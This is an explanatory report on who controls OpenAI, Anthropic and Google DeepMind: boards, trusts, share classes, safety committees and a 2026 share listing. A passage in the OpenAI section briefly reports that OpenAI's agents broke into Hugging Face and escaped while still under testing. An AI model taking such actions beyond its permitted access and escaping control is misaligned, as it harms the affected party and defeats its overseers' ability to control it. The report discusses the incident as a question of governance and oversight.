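The best evidence of the committee's influence came from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified at the trial on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before it finished a review. He said that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony shows that the committee does more than approve whatever managers submit, but he didn't give enough detail to show how much more. A two-day delay to finish a test is very different from a two-month delay that lets a competitor get ahead, and OpenAI has not said which models the committee held up or why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

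A request for delay is also easier to enforce than the dismissal of a chief executive. Employees are unlikely to threaten to resign over a late model, and Microsoft has no reason to offer them all jobs if a model is late. The committee may therefore have more power in practice than the 2023 board did, even though its formal power is narrower. A delay would be harder to enforce if it held back an important model for months while investors were waiting for the revenue.

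### Nearly the same people on both boards

The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them, all but Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers.

So when the Foundation's board decides whether to remove directors of the business, most of its members are judging themselves and their colleagues. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But she thought the agreement was much better than the earlier plan, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

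OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and the business advancing together. This concern is reasonable because a separate Foundation board could know too little about the company it was supposed to control. Under the memorandum, however, Kolter already attends the business's board meetings without a vote and receives all the information that its directors regularly get. OpenAI could give every Foundation director the same access without making them directors of the business.

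Overlap could even weaken shareholders more than it strengthens the mission. The coalition Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors care mainly about the business, their special rights will mostly protect them against large investors such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such rights to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk.

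The overlap extends to the Safety and Security Committee. In 2025 its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If nobody has left, Christiano is the fifth member, and three of the five are also directors of OpenAI Group. The mission-only duty applies to them when they work on safety, but it can't remove the pressures of their other job.

### Christiano's appointment

The agreements required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who served only the Foundation. It appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline and amid public anger over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

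Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the requirement as at least two directors who don't serve on the business's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that. The wording differs slightly in California's memorandum, which says that a "current" Foundation director will serve only on the nonprofit's board, and in OpenAI's description, which said that a second director would "transition" to this role. Those versions suggest moving an existing director off the business's board, which would have reduced the overlap more than adding a new person did.

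Christiano's views matter more than the timing. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Christiano sees a significant near-term risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it acted well. A company that wanted a docile committee would probably not have chosen him. The OpenAI Foundation says its governance is stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions.

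Still, he is one member of a part-time committee. If the others disagree with him, his clearest remaining option may be to resign and say why. That would embarrass OpenAI but also remove its best-qualified critic from the board.

### Who does the committee's work?

There is no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the Foundation had hired people for grants and general operations, but apparently nobody to help it oversee the business. The Foundation also had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the business was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety.

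Kolter and his colleagues therefore probably depend on OpenAI's employees for most of what they know about a model. Those employees may be excellent and honest, but they work for the managers whose decisions the committee is supposed to check. A few full-time experts who reported only to the committee could read test results, talk to researchers and notice what a summary had left out.

The Foundation could fix this quickly. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide the staff, models and research that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, it is probably because the Foundation hasn't insisted on them.

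The Hugging Face break-in made the gap look more serious. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs beforehand. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents when Christiano joined. The committee is best known for its power to halt a release, but that would not have been enough to prevent the break-in, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. The committee would have needed to use its broader authority over how OpenAI develops models.

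Outsiders can't verify most of the other commitments either. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of them and rated only five as clearly met. It presumed OpenAI was complying with another eight because it had no evidence to the contrary. It listed three as potentially broken: the mission-only duty, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The coalition opposed the restructuring, so it isn't neutral, but OpenAI could answer many of its doubts by publishing a few documents.

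OpenAI defends its structure in *Built to benefit everyone* as the strongest "mission-focused governance" in the industry. The claim has some merit, because OpenAI has a committee with a written power to stop a release and a legal duty to ignore profit when it decides, which is more than Google DeepMind or Anthropic has publicly set up. But a few part-time directors exercise this power in private, which makes it hard to evaluate, and OpenAI has asked the public to take much of it on trust.

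*OpenAI Report Card* notes that the California attorney general's office is investigating the break-in. That investigation may be a better test of whether control over OpenAI works. If officials use the memorandum to demand the committee's records, they could establish what its members knew and when.

### What a share listing could change

The listing that OpenAI expects in 2027 wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's control. OpenAI Group would normally need the Foundation's written approval to share the power to elect directors with the public, and the Foundation would have to warn California's attorney general first. But nine of the 11 Foundation board members who would decide whether to approve this also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm in advance that the Foundation's special stock and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

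If they do, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company and so be exempt from the usual stock-exchange rules on independent directors. The memorandum would fill much of this gap because it requires a majority of independent directors and independent committees for audit, pay and nominations.

Public shareholders could still put more pressure on the board. A delay that now worries a few large investors privately could cut the share price by a tenth in an afternoon and shrink the savings of thousands of employees. The directors would have a legal duty to ignore this in safety decisions. But the board also had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, and that did not protect it from staff and investors who opposed the decision.

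A listing would also have some benefits for outsiders, because OpenAI would have to disclose its main governance documents and its directors' dealings with the company. It might also have to publish the terms of the Foundation's warrant and the committee's contract. Investors who want to know whether a committee can stop OpenAI's next big product would have a financial reason to read these documents closely.

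## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares are publicly traded?

Anthropic's seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust together control the company, and the people who bought its shares in November 2026 have almost no say. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders can choose the other three because they hold a majority of the general vote. This should give the trust more power than the founders on the board, but a board committee and the staff can block its choice for one of the four seats. Another difficulty is that the trust had left a seat empty for five months by late October.

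### The trust's original design

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and announced the finished design in 2023. Anthropic explained that AI could greatly help or harm people who have no contract with the company, and that ordinary corporate law gives those people no power over its directors. Only stockholders can elect or remove directors, so Anthropic made the trust a stockholder and required its trustees to weigh the public's interests alongside those of investors.

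The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows. Its trustees serve a stated purpose, which mirrors Anthropic's own, whereas trustees normally manage property for particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren. The trust has places for five trustees, and the rules bar them from having a financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, though they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to Morley and colleagues. Each term lasts a year. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), trustees can renew their terms without limit and must notify a board committee before they appoint anyone.

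The trustees have a broad right to ask Anthropic for information and resources. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a cost clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The company must also warn the trust before certain major actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to the blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

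*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Bilanz, goes further and describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 announcement mentions only advance notice, so the trustees could probably block decisions only through the directors they elect. The 2026 prospectus also states that the trustees have no authority over daily management and strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

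Anthropic introduced the trust's main power, electing directors, in stages. The trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. It would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes before the trust had full power.

### Late appointments and secret terms

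The trust was due to elect its first director in 2023 but did not do so until May 2024, when it appointed Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent. A press report from that month said the trust would be able to elect two directors from July 2024 and three from November. The trust's next publicly announced choice, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, joined the board in 2025. Chris Liddell followed in February 2026 and Vas Narasimhan on 14 April, when Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

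Anthropic therefore kept its promise of a majority within four years, but the trust took about 17 months to use the right it was supposed to gain in November 2024. It may have inherited Daniela Amodei's seat that month and chosen to leave her there, as a commenter on a LessWrong post about the trust believes. Good directors are hard to find, but 17 months is still slow for a body whose main job is to choose them.

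The majority then lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. His seat was still empty in late October.

The trust has also had trouble keeping trustees. Jason Matheny, who runs the research institute RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with its policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a job in the US government. The trust had replaced neither by the end of May 2024, which left it with three trustees instead of five.

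Critics also complained that outsiders could not read the trust's rules. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the trust might lose its powers as soon as it did something stockholders disliked. The threat alone could make trustees timid. He argued that Anthropic should publish the terms, not that the trust should have as much power as possible.

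Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, answered part of the criticism in 2024 by saying that Amazon and Google had no voting shares and that any supermajority would be counted without them. This dealt with the most obvious worry, that the two companies could abolish the trust. But Anthropic still hadn't published the trust agreement in early October 2026, when loops pointed out that a second unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might bind the trust to appoint particular directors. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October made many of the rules public.

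### The listing and the five share classes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed the next day at $88.91.

The record $81.3 billion sale grew after the banks running it used an option to buy more shares. According to Anthropic (2026), the public offering came to 1.127 billion shares, worth $93.5 billion at the offer price. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold.

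These investors gained little control for their money. The private buyers received non-voting shares, and the public shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, employees, founders and other investors | Yes | One vote per share; the whole class has 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
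| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects four of the seven directors |

Popular AI explains that Class F and Class T votes cannot be added together because they apply to different decisions. Class F counts towards general shareholder votes, while Class T counts only towards the trust's own seats. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

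Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. These figures exclude the extra shares that the banks bought, which reduce each stake by about 0.15 percentage points. Google's stake includes $10 billion of shares it bought in the private sale. That purchase reduced the further financing Google had offered Anthropic from $20 billion to $10 billion. Amazon bought no shares in the private sale. Its stake comes from earlier investments, including loans that became shares when Anthropic went public.

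Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund, so the fund's wealth doesn't come with votes either.

### How a dispute would play out

If the founders oppose a proposal that every other shareholder backs, the Class F share alone defeats it by 50.1% to 49.9%. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so the actual margin would be wider, at about 59% to 41%. Amazon's stake implies that Anthropic has about 13.3 billion shares. Amazon and Google hold 28% of them without votes, which leaves at most 9.6 billion Class A shares. The founders' combined 1.7 billion are therefore at least 17% of Class A and carry at least 8.7% of the general vote, on top of the Class F share's 50.1%.

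Public shareholders could win if the founders disagreed. Four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. If fewer than four agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If three founders were in favour, three were against and one abstained, the same proposal would pass easily. But Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

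A dispute inside the board would go differently. Suppose the four directors elected by the trust want to postpone an expensive training run and the other three do not. With a full board, the trust's directors win the vote four to three. They would lose if one of them changed sides, and any of them could, because directors owe their duty to the company, not to the trust.

With one of the trust's seats empty, the same vote would be tied three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei's side would win. Amodei could not break a tie over his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest, but a tied motion normally fails, so he would probably keep his job.

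The trust has the least freedom when it wants to replace the "designated" director, who holds one of its four seats. According to Ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, when the trust proposes a new designated director or tries to remove the current one, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and refer the decision to a vote of Anthropic's staff. If the staff side with the committee, the trust can't make the change. The committee has no such power when the trust removes the designated director for misconduct.

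This narrow rule matters because the trust can fill only three of the seven seats without the committee's approval, and it needs a fourth for a majority. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also sits on the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic used its exemption as a controlled company to put her there.

It is hard to predict how the staff would vote. Many of them want to be able to slow AI development, and some joined Anthropic because of its mission. But much of their wealth is in Anthropic shares, and they may trust founders they know more than trustees they have never met. In 2023, OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed Altman against the board, threatening to resign en masse. TechCrunch compared the two cases and concluded that Anthropic seems to have written this kind of employee power into its formal rules. A vote is probably better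 than a mass threat to resign, since it has clear limits and the company survives it. But it makes the trust less independent of the company it is supposed to check.

### How the founders' control could end

The founders lose their special vote if the number of them in the company that holds the Class F share stays below three for 90 days. They can also give it up from November 2036, ten years after the listing, but they are not required to.

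Control could become very concentrated before then. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote, so if only three were left, two people could cast 50.1% of the votes.

Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary shareholders will elect the three directors the trust does not elect. They won't be able to replace all three at once, because the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used this arrangement against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since moved to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders.

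The trust would continue, and for the first time it would not share power with the founders. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. That may overstate its role, because the trustees would still only choose directors, but no rival would have comparable power.

### How the trust could end

The Class T share has no expiry date. Once the founders' control is over, ordinary shareholders will be able to end the trust with an 85% vote, and the trustees will be able to end it with the board's approval. Investors with just over 15% of the votes could therefore block such a shareholder vote. Amazon and Google could not vote their Class N shares on this, but an unconnected buyer of those shares could.

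The rules are less clear while the founders are in control. Stokel-Walker says that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties. Mowshowitz interprets the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he means that they can change the trust's basic powers, as well as block one appointment, this is the most serious weakness in the structure, because the trust exists partly to check these same people. Investors, whom the critics worried about in 2024, would then be a much smaller threat.

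Anthropic has also planned for what happens if someone with no commitment to its mission acquires the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the rules on its public benefit purpose. This is a weak safeguard because those rules give directors wide discretion, and the new holder could choose directors who would use it.

### Giving away the money but not the votes

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. At the offer price, each founder's 240 million shares are worth about $19.9 billion, so each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. Together they would give away about $112 billion, one of the largest philanthropic gifts ever. For now this is only a pledge, and its value depends on the share price when they give.

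Anthropic's founders can give away most of their stock without losing control, because the votes come with the Class F share. According to Lichtenberg, a founder can keep a say in how those votes are cast even after giving away 98% of their stock. At Alphabet, Page and Brin's votes come with their own shares, so they would lose some of their votes if they gave those shares to a charity that sold them.

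In the most extreme case, three founders would remain and each would have kept only 2% of today's holding, or 4.8 million shares. Two of them could then decide most shareholder votes while owning about 0.07% of the company between them. Founders with less money at stake have less reason to put profit before safety, but they also lose less if they run the company badly, and other shareholders cannot remove them.

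### Who sits on the board and the trust

Kreps's departure is the only change to the board since May. The table shows the board's members in late October and who chooses the director for each seat now that the shares are listed.

| Director | Role | Who fills the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei | Chair of the board, president, member of the nominating committee | General shareholder vote |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | General shareholder vote |
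| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital | General shareholder vote |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Member of the safety and risk committee | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Member of the safety and risk committee | The trust |
| Vacant since 22 May | – | The trust |

Anthropic did not say that the trust had appointed Liddell. Loops infers from the other directors' seats that the trust appointed him, which also fits Anthropic's statement in April that the trust's appointees had become a majority.

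Neil Buddy Shah still chairs the trust, and Richard Fontaine is the next longest-serving trustee. Ben Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Christopher Stubbs in October. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic published its final prospectus in November.

### Does this protect the mission or the founders?

The structure protects Anthropic from its investors very well. They can sell their shares, and a large enough group can sue, but they can't vote out the board or sell the company to someone who would abandon its safety work. Amazon and Google have more influence as suppliers than as shareholders. Their contracts give them rights over such things as when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

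The structure also entrenches the founders, because the 50.1% that protects the mission from shareholders protects the founders from them too. Such structures are increasingly common in the technology industry. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years of trading. This doesn't prove that founder control is good for investors, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on it, and it is even weaker evidence about whether founder control is good for safety.

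The founders' control is a problem for the mission only if they stop serving it, which could happen without any greed. They believe that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to make AI safer, and people who believe this can talk themselves into a series of small compromises to keep up. Shareholders probably wouldn't stop them, since most would want Anthropic to move faster. The trust is the only body inside Anthropic's structure with both the duty to stop the founders and some of the power to do it.

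How well the trust would do this depends heavily on the trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders took part in choosing the first trustees, which he said could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Cuéllar's move from the trust to a senior job at the company raises another doubt, because a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the company's managers. So far there is no public example of the trust opposing them.

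The trust has had no AI safety specialist since Christiano and Matheny left, which makes its task harder. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post points out that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He therefore seems to take the danger seriously, but he may not be able to tell when a safety test is poor. The board does not fill the gap, since its safety and risk committee consists of a pharmaceutical executive and a former finance chief. Both men know a lot about managing risk in large organisations, but they would need outside experts to challenge Anthropic's researchers on a technical question.

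The trust could address this by appointing AI safety specialists to its own vacant place and to the empty seat on the board. If that board seat is the designated one, filling it would also need the consent of the nominating committee or, failing that, the staff.

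## Who controls Google DeepMind inside Alphabet?

Alphabet's management controls Google DeepMind, and nobody outside the company has a corporate right to overrule it. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have enough votes to replace the board. The lab's founders spent about seven years trying to get a different arrangement, first as a condition of selling DeepMind and then in negotiations with its new owner.

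### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders needed money and computing power, but they worried about what a large company might do with general AI. At their request, Google agreed to an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on using DeepMind's work for military or intelligence purposes.

The ethics board had a stronger legal basis than outsiders first realised. In 2019 the Economist's sister magazine *1843* reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement as part of the sale, under which the board would control any AGI that DeepMind built. Neither company has published the text, so it is unclear who would choose the board's members or whether Google could cancel the agreement.

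Google never officially disclosed who sat on the board, and it seems to have met only once. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a meeting at SpaceX with Musk, Page, Hassabis, Google's then chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman. Musk, who was supposed to help oversee DeepMind, came away thinking the exercise was worthless. By the end of 2015 he had helped found OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind.

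The 2014 military ban lasted longer. But Nolan reports that since April 2026, Google's contract with the Pentagon has allowed the military to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, so the ban has either lapsed or does not cover the lab's main product, and Google has not explained which.

### Project Mario

In 2015 Google reorganised itself as a group of companies under a new parent, Alphabet. Several of its projects became separate companies with their own chief executives, and DeepMind's founders saw a chance to gain more independence too. Insiders called the negotiations that followed Project Mario.

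*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind, describes the founders' plan for a board of nine. DeepMind would choose three members, Alphabet would choose three, and the other three would be independent. A majority would need five votes, so in a dispute either company would have had to persuade at least two of the independent members. They would have decided, for example, whether Alphabet could release a system that DeepMind thought was dangerous.

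Pichai, who then ran Google but not yet Alphabet, refused in 2017. The founders believed that AGI would be too powerful for one company to control, and after the ethics board failed, they had little reason to rely on informal promises. But Google had good reasons to refuse. It owned DeepMind outright and paid for its researchers and computers. Pichai was rebuilding Google's products around AI, and an independent board could have kept the company's best AI research out of them. Alphabet's directors would also have had trouble explaining to shareholders why they had given up control of a valuable business and agreed to keep funding it.

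Parmy Olson, who reported on the talks for the Wall Street Journal in 2021, found that the founders had sought other structures, including a legal form used by nonprofit groups. They also considered turning DeepMind into a "global interest company", a type of organisation they had devised to serve the public as well as its owner.

Meanwhile, DeepMind was becoming more expensive. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. Google ended the talks in 2021, and Hassabis told the staff in April of that year. According to Olson, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's AI instead.

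The book's publicity advertises "unprecedented access", so Mallaby is probably more reliable on what DeepMind's founders wanted than on what Google's managers were thinking. But Olson's earlier reporting supports the main point that the founders asked for independence for years and Google said no.

The nine-member board might have protected less than the founders hoped, because DeepMind would still have relied on Alphabet for money and computers. OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that legal authority is of limited use when the staff and the largest investor disagree with a decision. Still, the plan would have given outsiders votes, and nobody outside Alphabet's management has had a comparable say over DeepMind since.

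### The merger with Google Brain

Even after the talks failed, DeepMind remained somewhat separate from Google. It had its own leaders in London, and Alphabet's accounts listed it among the "Other Bets", the group's more experimental companies.

ChatGPT made that distance harder to justify. Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search business. It had two leading AI labs, both working on large language models and competing for the same computers. In April 2023 Pichai merged them into Google DeepMind. Hassabis told staff they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions, according to besthub.dev's summary of the announcements, *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*.

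The merger put Hassabis in charge of Google's most important models and of many researchers who had never worked for him. In return, the lab became responsible for Google's products. The lab's founders had wanted to separate it from Google, but in October 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app, one of Google's main consumer services, into Google DeepMind.

### The reorganisation of August 2026

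Pichai had already begun to work more directly with Hassabis's deputy, Kavukcuoglu. In June 2025 he made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, to get the lab's models into products faster. Reuters reported that Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California and report to Pichai in that role, while still reporting to Hassabis as the lab's chief technology officer.

On 5 August 2026 Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, including its frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's tools for developers. Hassabis became its chair, a job that mainly involves advising Kavukcuoglu and working with Pichai on long-term strategy. The chair of a company normally leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but Google announced no such board for Google DeepMind, which is a unit of a larger company.

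In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the move as something Hassabis wanted. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he had decided to give up daily management to focus on the big picture. Pichai wrote that they had been discussing such a role for a long time.

There is a less flattering explanation for the move. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) discusses it alongside the late Gemini model, the departures and the anger over the Pentagon contract. Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026) describes two competing explanations for why Hassabis stepped back. Both could be true, since Hassabis may have wanted to do something else and Pichai may have wanted someone else to fix Gemini.

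The news shocked the London office. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Some staff wondered whether he would eventually leave.

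Google disputed this. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London, and that Google DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

Three anonymous engineers can't speak for thousands of colleagues, and Google may well leave researchers free to choose their projects. But Google's reply doesn't remove the main reason for concern, which is that the person who runs the lab now works at Google's headquarters and the lab no longer has its own chief executive.

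Alphabet's legal power over the lab did not change in August. The lab had no formal check on Alphabet, which could already have overruled or replaced Hassabis. But doing so would have been awkward, because Hassabis is a founder and a Nobel laureate with a large public following, and his resignation in protest would have been front-page news. Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind for 13 years and may be just as willing to object, but Pichai could replace him more easily. The reorganisation therefore probably weakened an informal check on Alphabet.

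### Page and Brin's votes

Page and Brin gave up their management jobs at Alphabet in 2019 but are still directors. Alphabet has three classes of shares, and the founders' power comes from the smallest class. The April 2026 share counts in the table come from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a listed company sends to shareholders before a vote.

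| Class | Votes per share | Portion of all shares | Portion of all votes | Main holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% | The public |
| B | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% | Page, Brin and a few others; not traded |
| C | 0 | 45.0% | None | The public and employees |

Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin has 25.3%, a combined 52.7%. Their voting shares make up only about 6.2% of Alphabet's stock, although they may also own Class C shares, which the proxy statement's ownership table omits. The largest outside holder listed, the investment company BlackRock, has 2.5% of the votes.

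Neither founder has a majority alone, so the other shareholders would decide if the two disagreed. Together, the founders can elect every director, since the whole board stands for election each year. Shareholders can also remove directors without giving a reason.

Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, so new awards reduce the founders' ownership but not their votes. They would lose votes much faster by selling their own shares. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it, and loses nine of its ten votes. If Page and Brin sold about 71 million Class B shares, or 9.5% of what they hold, they would have less than half of the votes. They would still win almost any vote, because the other shareholders would have to be nearly unanimous to beat them.

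Other investors would like to end this arrangement. In June 2026 a proposal to give every share one vote failed with 31.1% support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, estimates that about 96% of the votes from outside Class B were in favour. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the estimate assumes that every Class B share voted with the board.

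Brin also has influence that doesn't depend on his votes. He came out of retirement to work on Gemini, and one engineer told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on" and that they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. In February 2025 the New York Times reported a memo in which Brin recommended 60-hour weeks to the Gemini team and wrote that the final race to AGI was under way. Managers might find it hard to tell him that a model should be delayed.

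### Directors without an AI mission

Alphabet's directors may delay a model for safety reasons if they think the delay serves the company's long-term interests. But Alphabet's charter has no public-benefit purpose, so the directors have no separate duty to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Google's AI Principles are company policy, which is why Google could drop its weapons pledge in 2025 without asking shareholders.

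The whole board oversees AI strategy and risk. In October 2025 it also set up a Risk and Compliance Committee, whose work covers AI "as needed" and which met once that year. Alphabet had agreed earlier in 2025 to create such a committee to settle a shareholder lawsuit about competition law. The committee is therefore weak evidence that the board had become more worried about AI, though Alphabet presents it as a sign of its commitment to oversight. Its three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, have all held senior jobs in finance.

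The pension plan of the United Church of Canada led a shareholder proposal to give Alphabet's Audit Committee formal responsibility for AI, including its effects on human rights. The plan complained that Alphabet had removed human rights from its committees' written duties in October 2025, leaving nobody clearly accountable. The board replied that all its directors regularly discuss AI and that their technical knowledge made the change unnecessary.

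The proposal got 3.7% of the vote. Page and Brin's shares alone can't explain the defeat, because *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that only 11.5% of the votes from outside Class B supported it. Most of Alphabet's investors apparently want more power over the company but are not asking for this kind of AI oversight. So giving every share one vote might not make Google DeepMind more cautious.

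### The safety councils

Google DeepMind has two internal councils that deal with safety. Google DeepMind (2025) describes them in an article on its approach to AGI:

- The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures.
- The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led its work on responsibility.

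The councils also have a role in the Frontier Safety Framework, the lab's rules for dangerous capabilities. The lab does not appear to have published their full membership or said whether the August reorganisation changed who leads them.

All the leaders Google DeepMind has named are its employees. Legg has worried about the dangers of AI for longer than almost anyone in the industry, and he probably understands them better than most independent directors would. But they all ultimately answer to Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, who can reorganise a council or move its leaders to other jobs. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also depends heavily on the company's staff, but its members are directors of a separate charity, and OpenAI's managers have no formal power to dismiss them.

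Alphabet told shareholders that internal committees including senior managers and board members oversee how it handles AI risk. These committees may give researchers a way to raise concerns with the company's leaders. There is no public record of a council stopping a model against the wishes of Google's managers, and no public rule on what would happen if one tried. The councils may have privately persuaded managers to change or delay models, but outsiders can't check.

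### Does a rich parent make the lab safer?

Google DeepMind can afford to wait because Alphabet made a profit of $132 billion in 2025 and brought in $165 billion in cash from its operations. About every six weeks, those operations bring in as much as the $20 billion OpenAI has been seeking from investors. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without them because it also has its own chips, a cloud business and popular products.

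The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro partly support this, because they put Google in no financial danger. But engineers blamed the delays on its models' weak programming skills rather than on safety concerns, so the delays don't show that Google would choose to hold back a model for safety.

Being owned by Alphabet frees Google DeepMind from the pressure to raise money, but it may add pressure to defend Alphabet's existing business. Search brought in 56% of Alphabet's revenue in 2025, and a better chatbot could take away many search users. When ChatGPT appeared to threaten that business, Google hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed Bard making a factual mistake.

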